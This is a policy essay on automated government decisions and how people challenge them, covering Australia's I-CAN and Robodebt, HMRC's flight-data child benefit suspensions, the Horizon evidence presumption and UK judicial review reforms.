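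Australia plans to use another tool, I-CAN, to determine funding under the National Disability Insurance Scheme. Weisenberger (2026), in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, says this will affect 800,000 people. The government calls the tool the gold standard, but Weisenberger, relying on an anonymous tip and a researcher's submission to the Senate, reports that nobody has properly validated or independently reviewed it for this purpose. It may also meet the legal definition of a medical device, but the regulator had received no request to approve it.

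Guardian Australia reported in December 2025 that, under the plans at the time, agency staff would have no discretion to change the funding that the system calculated. The tribunal that hears appeals would lose its power to alter a person's plan and could only send the person back for another assessment. The final arrangements may differ, but under those plans someone could win an appeal, answer the same questions again and receive the same budget.

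British-style safeguards would not suit these systems well. A human takes part from the beginning, and in the aged-care programme the assessor may be the best-informed person involved. But she lacks the authority to depart from the result, so her involvement would not be meaningful under the ICO's test. A right to human intervention would then be useful only if the reviewer had more power than the assessor and could do more than check that she had entered the answers correctly.

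### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green doubts the effectiveness of remedies such as letting the assessor override the tool. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does, while others require officials to keep their discretion or to have meaningful input.

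He argues that people are generally bad at the job these policies give them, because they often fail to notice an algorithm's mistakes and sometimes override it when it is right. He also argues that the policies make the algorithm easier to accept even so. A legislature that would never let an unreliable tool decide who goes to prison may let it advise a judge, on the assumption that the judge will catch its errors. If the judge doesn't, the tool does much the same harm as if it had decided alone, and the blame falls on the judge rather than on the agency that bought the tool or the company that built it.

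Green would therefore require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would review that justification before the agency could go ahead. Before I-CAN determined anybody's budget, the agency would need the validation that Weisenberger found missing, and a promise that staff could override the tool would not be enough.

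The evidence for the first part is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests, since the call screeners in Allegheny County did catch some faulty scores. But they had heard the callers themselves, which supports his demand for evidence about each arrangement rather than a general faith in people. The second part is plausible but harder to test, because that would require knowing which tools a government would have abandoned if it could not have promised human oversight. The British department's medical matching tool fits the pattern, since officials identified the danger that reviewers would defer to the tool but relied on them anyway.

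### The case for letting the machine decide

If human oversight adds so little, a government might remove the human and keep the tool. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) start with the failings of the officials whom software would replace, who get tired, forget things and look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. They cite research that found that criminal sentences vary with the defendant's race, and that decisions on disability benefits differ markedly from one American official to another. A claimant assigned to a harsh official also has grounds for complaint, but will probably never know it.

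They argue that a particular tool should be compared with the people now doing the job, and that American law presents no inherent barrier to replacing those people. They cite an estimate that algorithms could reduce pretrial jailing by up to 42% without increasing crime. Another study found that machine learning could help inspectors find up to 600% more breaches of water-pollution rules.

These are estimates of what algorithms could achieve, and a real court might not get the same results, if only because judges can ignore the advice. Both examples involve predicting something that investigators can later check, such as whether a factory was polluting a river, but no later event will show whether a disabled man should have had 20 hours of care a week or 26. For decisions like that, it is hard to say what outperforming an official would mean unless people first agree on whose judgment to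 measure the software against.

Coglianese and Lai also point out that correcting one shared algorithm may be easier than retraining many officials. This is true once somebody has found the fault and the agency is willing to fix it, but the Houston school district was unwilling to do so.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, concludes that neither accuracy, participation, the giving of reasons nor the wider effects on society justifies a general right to a human decision. In most cases, he would instead give people an enforceable right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" that also respects due process, privacy and equality.

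In statistics, a score is calibrated if outcomes occur as often as it predicts. Suppose a department's software gives each of 1,000 claims a 70% chance of containing an overpayment. If investigators find overpayments in about 700, the score is well calibrated for that group, even though the other 300 or so claimants have done nothing wrong.

A score that is calibrated overall can also be wrong for a minority. Suppose that 100 of those 1,000 claimants have recently left a job, as Denise had, and that duplicate wage reports are common among them. Investigators find overpayments in 52 of these 100 claims and in 648 of the other 900. The total is 700, so the score looks perfect, although it considerably overstates the risk for people like Denise. Finding this fault would require testing the score separately for people who had changed jobs, which Denise could not do from her own file. Enforcing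 Aziz Huq's right would require an auditor or a court with access to thousands of cases, but it could then protect people who never complain.

Green and the defenders of automation agree that adding a person to a process does not guarantee a better decision. Coglianese and Lai also tell administrators to check that a tool is likely to beat the status quo before adopting it. The two sides disagree more about whom the agency must convince. Coglianese and Lai largely leave that judgment to responsible administrators, while Green wants the public to have a say before the tool goes into use. Green has the stronger case on this point, given the record of agencies such as the one in Arkansas, whose officials could not explain their own algorithm.

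### Being heard by a person

Some people would object to a machine's decision even if it were accurate. On this view, a government that takes away someone's income should treat her as a person who can give her own account of her life, and she can only give it to someone capable of understanding it and perhaps of changing his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson add an argument about equality. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be able to find themselves being judged in the same way, which will never happen to a machine.

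The argument explains why the Australian aged-care tool is troubling even if its classifications are usually reasonable. The US Supreme Court held in 1936 that "the one who decides must hear". In the Australian programme, the assessor listens to the older woman but an algorithm decides, so the sympathetic person she spoke to could not help her.

But dignity is a weaker reason for having a human make every decision in the first place. Clerks have long refused benefits on paper without meeting the claimant, and a hurried official can be more humiliating than a form. Some people would rather answer questions about incontinence or debt on a screen, and few feel insulted when software approves their claim overnight. A human could also hear the person after the decision, which is roughly what Article 22C offers, but a hearing two months after payments stop is late for someone living from week to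 week.

The argument best supports a narrower right: to be heard, before serious harm, by somebody with the power to change the result. This would also have made the decision in Denise's case more accurate, because an official who telephoned her before suspending the payments would have learned that she had left the job and received her final wages once. If the department suspends 10,000 claims a year and each call takes 20 minutes, the calls would take about 3,300 hours, which is roughly the work of two full-time officials. Most taxpayers would probably not want such a call about their tax code, and an authority that issues 30 million codes a year would need more than 6,000 officials to make the calls.

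## Who has to prove that the system was wrong

Between August and October 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, stopped paying child benefit to 23,794 families and then wrote to them asking for proof that they still lived in the country. A party with the burden of proof must prove a disputed fact or lose. No court had placed that burden on these parents, but a mother who could not show where she lived, or who never saw the letter, would still lose the benefit. Australia's earlier Robodebt scheme similarly made welfare recipients disprove debts.

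### Child benefit and the flight records

About 6.9 million families receive child benefit, and a parent who moves abroad usually stops being eligible. HMRC relies on parents to report the move, and may have no contact with a family between the first claim for a baby and the child's sixteenth birthday. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find claimants who had left the UK. The Home Office compared child benefit claims with airline passenger data and gave HMRC the names of claimants who seemed to have spent at least 12 weeks abroad.

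Airlines send these data before a flight leaves, so the data show who planned to travel. Anyone who abandoned a trip at the last minute could appear to have gone abroad and stayed there. This happened to a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. The data also covered only flights, so people seemed never to have returned if they flew out and came home by ferry, or flew from Northern Ireland and came back across the Irish land border.

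HMRC knew that the data could not establish where anyone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked whether each claimant had recent wages from a UK employer, and dropped about one match in eight because they found such wages. HMRC then suspended 3,656 claims and found 61% of them ineligible. It took this as support for suspending payments immediately, although about four in ten of the families affected had been entitled to the money.

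For the full exercise, HMRC could not get the experienced staff it had planned to use. It considered the wage check too complicated for temporary workers and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. It also searched five years of travel instead of one, an unplanned change that it noticed only later.

Parents had a month to send return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from the family doctor. Those who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area received a 14-page form with 73 questions. Families who had never boarded their flight, for example, had no return ticket to send. HMRC had good evidence about many of these parents in the payroll records it already held. After it brought back a simpler wage check at the end of October, it automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November.

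HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment manually. But it had done so under the wider definition, which includes software that selects cases for an official. An official who had a flight match but no wage check could add little to what the software had found.

In September 2026, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), sent MPs nearly complete results. About 14,400 families had been eligible, or 61% of the cases HMRC had closed. In Northern Ireland, 744 out of 826 had been eligible. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* reported that HMRC's earlier count, for the period to 31 October 2025, was only 3,673.

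| Position at | Found eligible | Found ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

The number of cases ruled ineligible rose from 1,000 to 9,600 in two months, apparently because HMRC was closing cases in which nobody had replied. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that Marks said in January that the parents in some 5,600 open cases had not answered letters or calls, and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. HMRC then closed most of the open cases as ineligible in February. Roughly half of the 9,600 cases therefore seem to have been ruled ineligible because the parents did not reply.

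Many of those people had probably emigrated, since people who have left the UK are unlikely to answer letters sent to their old address. But others may have been ill or have moved within the UK, and the ineligible total has since fallen by about 300 as parents asked HMRC to reconsider. Some parents may also have been wrongly counted as eligible, because from late October HMRC let parents confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The number of suspensions counted as wrong therefore depends partly on who had to provide evidence and what they had to prove.

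Asking parents before suspending their benefit would have cost fairly little. At the current rate of £27.05 a week for a first child, an extra month of benefit comes to about £117. Paying that to 9,300 ineligible families with one child each would cost £1.1 million, while HMRC estimates that the exercise saved £60 million. Since March 2026, HMRC has checked wages first and given parents at least a month to reply before suspending payments. By late July it had closed about 650 cases under the new process, and almost half of those families were ineligible.

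HMRC backdated the payments it restored. By April 2026 it had also paid £3,200 in compensation, shared among 51 people.

### The presumption that the computer worked

Criminal courts in England and Wales used to require proof that a computer was operating properly before relying on its evidence, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, according to Computer Weekly. Since 2000, they have presumed that it was. The presumption is rebuttable, according to the Expert Witness Institute's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. If a defendant can show that the software may not have been working correctly, the side relying on the evidence has to prove that it was.

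There is a practical case for this rule. Criminal trials are full of text messages, phone records and camera footage, and calling engineers to vouch for devices that nobody doubts would waste a lot of time. But Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, criticises the Law Commission, the official law-reform body behind the change, for reasoning from the example of breath-testing devices. A breath tester does one job, and the police can check it against a sample of known alcohol content. A national accounting system that takes in transactions from thousands of shops is much harder to check.

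Horizon was such a system. The Post Office, a state-owned company, used it to keep the accounts of branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters. It only recorded sales and calculated how much money a branch should have, and it was not AI. Faults in it made money appear to be missing, and courts convicted hundreds of innocent people. Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* puts the number of cases at more than 900. Parliament passed a law in 2024 to quash convictions in bulk, and the government has set up several compensation schemes.

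Suppose Horizon showed £8,000 missing from a branch. The prosecution would produce the figures, and the court would presume that the computer had calculated them correctly. The sub-postmaster could deny taking the money, but to cast doubt on the software she would need evidence of faults, and the records of those faults belonged to the Post Office and its supplier. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) observes that the party who has to challenge digital evidence is often the one least familiar with the technology.

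The presumption was only one cause of the wrongful convictions. In 2021 the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's problems properly or disclose them to defendants. Had it disclosed them, many defendants could have rebutted the presumption. This suggests that a duty to hand over fault logs might have protected people with less burden than a return to section 69. But a prosecutor who can rely on a presumption has less reason to look for faults.

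In May 2022 a minister said the government had no plans to review the rule because it had "wide application" and a defendant could rebut it (Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence*, 2022). The government changed its mind in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) invited views until 15 April that year. More than 18 months later, the government does not appear to have published a response, although Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent reform after the Horizon inquiry published its first volume in July 2025.

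The ministry wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. The child benefit exercise shows how awkward that distinction could be. An airline's passenger list is a record, but software uses it to generate a list of parents who have supposedly emigrated. People drew the wrong inference from the record, and the matching software may have worked exactly as its programmers intended.

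Risk scores raise the same difficulty. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project on AI in criminal justice, considers the presumption outdated for systems that produce probabilities. Even if a score of 70% is well calibrated, treating it as a verdict will be wrong for about three in ten of the people who receive it, so proving that the computer worked does little to show whether the verdict on any one person is right.

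The review also covers only criminal proceedings. Denise Harker's benefits tribunal doesn't have to apply the criminal presumption, but a judge there can still treat a tax record as correct until Harker disproves it, and could continue to do so if the presumption were abolished.

### Obstacles in judicial review

A parent who objected to HMRC's whole method, rather than its decision about her, would have needed judicial review. The court would not have decided whether she lived in Belfast, because judicial review leaves the merits of a decision to the public body. The procedure also assumes that the parties mostly agree on the facts. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, the UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) explains why this procedure suits automated decisions badly.

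Judges do not routinely order public bodies to disclose documents in these cases. They usually refuse a request for documents that would test the body's evidence unless something already suggests that the evidence is inaccurate. This is circular for a claimant who wants the documents to find out whether the evidence is accurate.

The court relies on the duty of candour, a public body's duty to tell the court all the relevant facts, including those that harm its case. A body that breaches it may have to pay costs, and the judge may draw conclusions against it. But judges disagree about when the duty begins. One court accepted in 2022 that it covers letters exchanged before a claim starts, while another said in 2023 that it usually begins when the court gives permission for the claim to proceed. A claimant may therefore need information about the software to get permission, but be unable to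 obtain it until permission has been given.

Sales (2025), in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, warns that officials may be unable to explain a system's decision well enough to defend it in court or meet the duty of candour. Even an honest department may therefore be able to disclose little about how a decision was made, because its officials may not understand the system.

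Expert evidence and cross-examination are rare. A court will admit an expert's report only if it reasonably needs one to decide the case. That can include cases where a claimant alleges that a decision involved a serious technical error, which should cover many challenges to software. The claimant still has to find and pay an expert, and obtain material for the expert to examine.

She must do all this quickly, because the claim has to start promptly, and in any event within three months of the grounds for it arising. Judges can extend the limit, but a claimant can't count on it. Privacy International's freedom-of-information requests about the IPIC tool took a year.

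A claimant who shows that a system often goes wrong may still not prove that the policy behind it is unlawful. In the *A* case in 2021, the Supreme Court held that a policy is not unlawful just because it creates a risk of unfair decisions. A court should ask whether officials can operate the policy lawfully, or whether its own requirements will lead to unlawful treatment in a material and identifiable number of cases. Under this test, HMRC might have argued that its staff could have considered each suspension properly, and that the 14,400 mistakes were bad administration of a lawful policy.

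### Grounds that may still succeed

A claimant may not have to show that the software was wrong if she can show that the official used it unlawfully.

When Parliament gives an official a discretion, she must be willing to consider the facts of each case. She may follow a general policy if she still listens to anyone with something new to say. A council officer who refuses a hardship grant to everyone with a low score, whatever they tell her, has unlawfully fettered her discretion. Sales thinks this rule may confine AI to an advisory role in decisions of that kind. The rule does not help where officials have no discretion, as when a department calculates a benefit from earnings. Courts have also become more sympathetic to policies that treat people consistently.

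Improper delegation is a related ground. If a statute gives a decision to a particular person, that person cannot hand it to somebody else. Officials may normally decide in a minister's name, under a rule from the 1943 case *Carltona*, but Sales warns against assuming that the rule extends to software. Taking a system's advice is lawful unless the system in effect dictates the result. Benefit claimants will find this ground hard to use, because the Social Security Act 1998 lets computers make decisions. It is more promising in areas such as housing, where Parliament may never have considered whether computers should decide.

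An official can also act unlawfully by relying on something irrelevant or ignoring something she had to consider. Sales wants judges to examine whether the inputs have a justifiable link to the decision, how accurate the system is in live use, and what it leaves out. On this approach, a parent could have argued that HMRC treated a travel plan as evidence of residence and ignored the wages in its own records. HMRC would have answered that it could suspend first and check the wages before making a final decision. No court has ruled on the point, but the parent's argument seems respectable because the Home Office had told HMRC not to use the data in isolation.

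Public bodies also have a duty, from *Tameside*, to make reasonable inquiries, which Sales suggests should include a reasonable examination of the risk that a system is biased. HMRC would have had a decent defence, because it had run a pilot and most of the suspended claims had proved ineligible. But the pilot included a wage check and used only one year of travel data, and HMRC dropped both limits afterwards. An internal audit found no formal assessment of the risks of HMRC's decisions. Even so, courts apply the duty cautiously, and a judge might well have excused HMRC because the pilot had looked so successful.

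The claimant's position is better where a statute imposes a stronger duty to inquire. In the *Bridges* case on live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached equality law by not doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Ed Bridges, who brought the case, did not have to prove that it was biased.

A claim of irrationality can also occasionally succeed. In *Johnson*, another 2020 case, four working mothers challenged the rules for universal credit, a means-tested benefit. When a monthly payday moved because of a weekend, the system could count two months' wages in one month and none in the next. The Court of Appeal held that the government had acted irrationally by leaving the problem unsolved. But everyone could see how the calculation worked, so the women did not need access to a secret model.

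### Lord Sales's proposals

Lord Sales wants judges to adapt these rules without waiting for Parliament, which has little time for the subject. In *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024), he went further than others in suggesting that courts may have to presume a decision was unlawful, and have a human official take it again, if the public body cannot explain through evidence how a system made or helped to make it.

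His November 2025 lecture leaves out that presumption but keeps a milder proposal from the 2024 paper. If there are signs of a systemic problem, the public body should have to explain how the system works and what results it produces beyond the claimant's own case, because the body has that information. Courts already apply this reasoning elsewhere. In a case from the Bahamas, an environmental group said that having to provide security for the other side's costs would stifle its claim, but gave no information about supporters who might pay. The group lost on that point because only it could have supplied the information.

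The two proposals would treat Denise differently. Suppose she challenges the practice of suspending payments on a match alone, and produces 30 other cases of duplicate wage reports. Under the milder rule, the department must explain the matching. If it gives an explanation that reveals no legal error, she loses. If it can't explain the matching, the judge may draw a conclusion against the department but doesn't have to. Under the presumption, the department's failure to explain would normally be enough for her to win, and an official would have to reconsider her case.

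Sales would also apply the duty of candour before a claim starts, extend the three-month limit more readily and group cases about the same system. He would accept more expert evidence and cross-examination, with confidentiality arrangements to protect a supplier's code. These suggestions may be at least as useful as a new burden, because a claimant needs some information before she can point to signs of a systemic problem.

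These proposals were made in lectures, and no court has to follow them. They also leave largely open how much explanation is enough. A department that had to trace every step from the data to the result could hardly use a large machine-learning model at all, while a court that accepted a general description might be satisfied with a supplier's brochure. A sensible standard would probably require the department to show what data the system used, how it had tested the system on people like the claimant, and what the official knew about the system's errors. HMRC could have met much of that standard in 2025, but it would have had to admit that it had not checked the wages.

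### What it would cost, and whether judges could do it

If anyone could demand a technical explanation by alleging a systemic fault, departments would defend hopeless cases with money that could have gone to claimants. Lord Bingham described disclosure as potentially "costly, time-consuming, oppressive and unnecessary", and Sales accepts that expert evidence about algorithms will be expensive and slow. The court that hears these claims already faces a sharp rise in applications, some of which people may be writing with chatbots.

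But a shared system also makes explanation cheaper. Say that a proper technical account costs £60,000 to prepare. If 100 people challenge the same software, the department can use one account in every case, at £600 each. If each of those claimants instead had to hire her own expert for £10,000, they would spend £1 million between them, and most would simply give up. Requiring some evidence of a wider problem before the burden shifts would keep out the weakest claims. (The figures are invented, but the department's advantage from reusing its work is real.)

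Sales notes that courts are poorly equipped to decide whether a system's error rate is statistically acceptable, and he has raised the possibility of an expert commission to examine code for them. A judge needs less technical knowledge to apply the burden of explanation. She can notice that the official responsible for a model can't say how it was tested, even if she doesn't understand the model herself.

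Even under a new rule about explanations, a judge could accept a fluent explanation that is wrong. The Arkansas agency admitted only under cross-examination that it had missed errors in its home-care algorithm, which is a good reason to allow more questioning of witnesses in English cases. Judges can also be too willing to trust the state, as Dutch courts were in the childcare benefits scandal, and the new rule alone would not fix that.

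The presumption of unlawfulness is riskier, because a department that can't explain a usually accurate system might have to stop using it and return to officials who are slower and no more accurate. Sales himself wants courts to avoid orders that would scrap an expensive and generally effective system, and to give public bodies time to fix the problems. For that reason, the milder burden looks like the better general rule. The presumption is easier to defend where a wrong decision could take away somebody's home, income or liberty, and where a person could easily retake the decision.

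### The proposed statutory duty of candour

Judges developed the duty of candour in judicial review, and the Public Office (Accountability) Bill would create a wider duty in statute. The bill is known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 football stadium disaster in which 97 Liverpool fans died and the police covered up their own mistakes. Full Fact (2026) explains that the duty would cover public authorities, officials and some private bodies carrying out public functions, and that the bill would create a criminal offence.

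The government introduced the bill on 16 September 2025. The following April, it asked MPs to carry the bill into the next session, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill carry over* (2026). A dispute over whether the bill should cover the intelligence services delayed it. Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, reports that the Commons approved it unanimously on 14 July 2026, with the services included and a secure process for sensitive information. The House of Lords was supposed to pass it within weeks. On 26 November, UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* still listed it as in the Lords, so the duty is not yet law.

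The bill might have helped the Horizon inquiry, because it would enforce candour towards inquiries and investigations. It would also make it an offence for officials to mislead the public, which could matter if a department knowingly exaggerated how well its software worked. But most people who dispute an automated decision never become part of an inquiry. In a judicial review about her benefit, Denise would probably still depend on the judge-made duty of candour, and the courts have not settled when that duty begins.

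## What happens when errors go unchallenged

Australian government departments already have a duty similar to candour. As "model litigants", they must give a tribunal all the relevant information and point out arguments for the other side that it has overlooked. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, failed in this duty for years while it ran Robodebt, a scheme for recovering overpaid benefits. Beach (2026), the federal judge who approved the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The government collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. People objected from the start, but the department kept using its method for four years.

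### How averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. For past years, the tax office could give Human Services only the total an employer had paid someone and the period it covered. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software divided a year's pay equally among 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

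Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and is unemployed for the other 13. He claims benefit only while he is out of work, and truthfully reports that he is earning nothing. The software spreads his A$26,000 over the whole year and calculates that he earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

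| | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each unemployed fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he was entitled to | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit he received | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$450 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Debt with the department's 10% "recovery fee" | A$0 | A$6,435 |

Denise Harker could have found a duplicate entry in her record, but this man's record has no mistake in it. His employer reported the right total, he reported the right earnings, and the software divided correctly. To defend himself, he has to realise that the department assumed he earned the same amount all year, and then find payslips to show that he didn't.

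Averaging does little harm to someone who earns a steady wage all year, or for part of the year if the employer has given the exact dates of the job, because the software often averaged over the period the employer gave. It fails for people whose hours vary. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Robodebt royal commission, explained in The Conversation that it is particularly bad for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. A student who graduates in November and starts a full-time job has months of study and months of wages in the same tax year.

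Officials had used averaging before, but rarely and usually with the person's agreement. According to extracts from the royal commission's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies for each tax year and could use legal powers to get information from employers. Robodebt began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years and left recipients to find the evidence, sometimes for jobs they had held five years earlier. If they didn't reply, the software averaged their income.

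Human Services had good reason to expect bad results. In 2014 it compared averaging with manual calculation and found that the two gave different debts in just over 95% of cases, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's published summary of the commission's report. Some of those differences may have been small. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond, so the department could expect a full-scale scheme to rely on averaging for most of its debts.

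According to a later, more favourable figure from Human Services, about 80% of the first letters it sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate, but that understated the errors. The 80% included people who had not replied and whose debts were calculated by averaging their income, so the department was counting false debts as successes.

### Who objected, and when

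People objected to the scheme before it began. In late 2014, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, had its own lawyers examine the idea.

| Date | Who raised the problem | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services | The proposal to cabinet left out averaging |
| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services | She went to her managers, then in January 2017 to the head of the department, who did not engage with her concerns |
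| December 2016 to January 2017 | Welfare groups, a whistleblower and journalists | The department changed parts of the process but kept averaging |
| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a tribunal member | The department neither appealed nor changed its method |
| July 2017 | Peter Hanks, a barrister, at a legal conference | The head of the department received a summary that evening and sought no legal advice |
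| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm advising Social Services | The department paid for the draft advice and never had it finalised |
| February 2019 | A benefit recipient, Ms Masterton, in the Federal Court | The department recalculated her debt and tried to avoid a ruling |

Cabinet might have stopped the scheme in March 2015 if it had known about the lawyers' advice. In February, the social services minister, Scott Morrison, had signed a briefing stating that the law would have to change. The proposal that reached cabinet a few weeks later, as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, stated that no legislation was needed. The royal commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the legal position had apparently reversed.

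The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in 2026 that Morrison had not acted corruptly but that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they prepared the proposal, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman two years later. The commission referred neither for prosecution because it lacked enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

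Staff who noticed errors could do little about them. According to the whistleblower, officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that a person or employer had already provided. When a journalist asked about these claims in January 2017, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, dictated a response in under 15 minutes. The response did not address the incorrect debts.

Benefit recipients who complained publicly took a further risk. The royal commission found that the government's media campaign had singled out people who complained, and that Tudge's use of information about recipients to discourage criticism was an abuse of power. Someone already ashamed of a debt who read about such treatment in a newspaper had good reason to pay and keep quiet.

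### Tribunal rulings that changed nothing

A person who disputed a debt could appeal to the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The hearing was private, the department did not normally attend, and the tribunal did not publish its decision. Either side could then ask for a new hearing at the second tier, which usually published its decisions.

Carney, a law professor who sat in the first tier, tried to settle whether averaging was lawful. He invited the Department of Human Services to his hearing in March 2017 and required it to answer several questions of law. It did not attend, and it left two of the questions unanswered in its written submissions. Carney ruled that averaged annual pay could not prove an overpayment, and directed the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had the power to obtain. The department's lawyers reviewed the ruling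 and found no legal error in it, but the department continued to average other people's income.

Kyrou, a judge, counts 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging, and about 114 that accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case, in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024). In a University of Sydney article (2023), Carney counts 220 rulings that found Robodebt invalid, a lower figure that may reflect a narrower definition. The department treated the minority of decisions that accepted averaging as permission to reject the reasoning of the majority.

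It also helped to keep the tribunal divided. In new cases, it did not mention the rulings it had lost or that it had accepted them. A tribunal member who had never heard of Carney's decision had to work out the law alone, and the only other person in the room was a benefit recipient who probably hadn't heard of it either.

In AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (April 2018), Carney asked whether the government was avoiding appeals because second-tier decisions are public. It did so in at least one case. The following month, a recommendation not to pursue a challenge warned that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and could undermine the whole approach.

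The official who managed the appeals branch gave a different explanation. She told the royal commission that she had not read Carney's ruling, and that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, 2023). That is about 33 decisions a year per person. Lawyers were already reviewing adverse decisions to see whether to appeal, and the branch kept a list of the ones about Robodebt. The department had the information it needed, but nobody was responsible for working out what the rulings meant for everyone else.

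Accepting these losses without appealing also cost the government little. The 431 rulings amount to about one for every thousand people with a debt. The average debt was about A$4,100, so giving up the full debt in 431 average cases would have cost A$1.8 million. A published ruling that averaging was unlawful would have put the whole A$1.763 billion at risk. Officials did not need to calculate this to have a reason not to appeal, since each could see that appealing was worse for the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the tribunal publish its significant first-tier decisions.

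### The investigation that cleared the scheme

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the national government, opened an inquiry into Robodebt in January 2017. The inquiry was probably the best chance to end the scheme early, because the Ombudsman could examine the whole system and demand documents.

Officials from Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff that month without disclosing the 2014 legal advice. Social Services then asked one of the lawyers behind that advice for another opinion, and she wrote, under pressure, that averaging could be used as a last resort. When the Ombudsman asked about the legal basis, Social Services at first withheld the 2014 advice. It handed over both opinions only after he had obtained Morrison's briefing from Human Services. It also told him, falsely, that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet the earlier concerns.

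The Ombudsman did not get his own legal advice, and his April 2017 report relied heavily on an assurance from the head of Social Services that the scheme was lawful. Ministers and officials cited the report for the next two years. The report therefore made the scheme harder to challenge, because anyone who doubted its legality had to explain why the Ombudsman had not.

Similarly, in 2019, a new Ombudsman's report was going to include a section on legality, but the head of Human Services told the Ombudsman that the legal position was "not uncertain", and he took the section out. Two weeks later, she received draft advice from government lawyers that Masterton had good prospects of winning her court case, but she did not correct what she had told the Ombudsman.

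### Why a court case ended it

Masterton's case posed a threat to the scheme that the tribunal cases had not, because the Federal Court sits in public and the department could not ignore its rulings on the law. Human Services recalculated her debt five days after she filed her claim, hoping to avoid a decision on averaging. A second recipient, Deanna Amato, sued in June 2019. The department could keep removing individual debts from dispute, but hundreds of thousands of other people could potentially bring claims.

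Defending these cases also forced the government to get proper legal advice. After the warning in March, officials took five months to prepare a request to the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. He advised on 24 September that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The responsible minister learned of this opinion on 29 October and announced on 19 November that the department would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. Lawyers started a class action the same day.

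The department went on sending out debts for nearly eight months after the draft advice. Hundreds of tribunal rulings had not stopped the practice, but ministers ended it within three weeks of receiving the Solicitor-General's opinion.

### What Robodebt cost

The government had budgeted to save A$4.77 billion by 2021–22. The royal commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run, suspend and unwind, a net loss of A$565 million. The settlement that Beach approved in June 2026 adds as much as A$548.5 million, bringing the net cost to up to about A$1.1 billion.

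The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) gives a much higher figure of more than A$2.4 billion. That is almost exactly the sum of the unlawful debts, the 2026 settlement and an earlier settlement of A$112 million. If that is how somebody calculated it, the figure overstates the public loss, because the government had no right to collect those debts in the first place. (Some recipients had in fact been overpaid. For one group in the class action, a proper calculation produced a debt at least as large as the amount the department had collected.)

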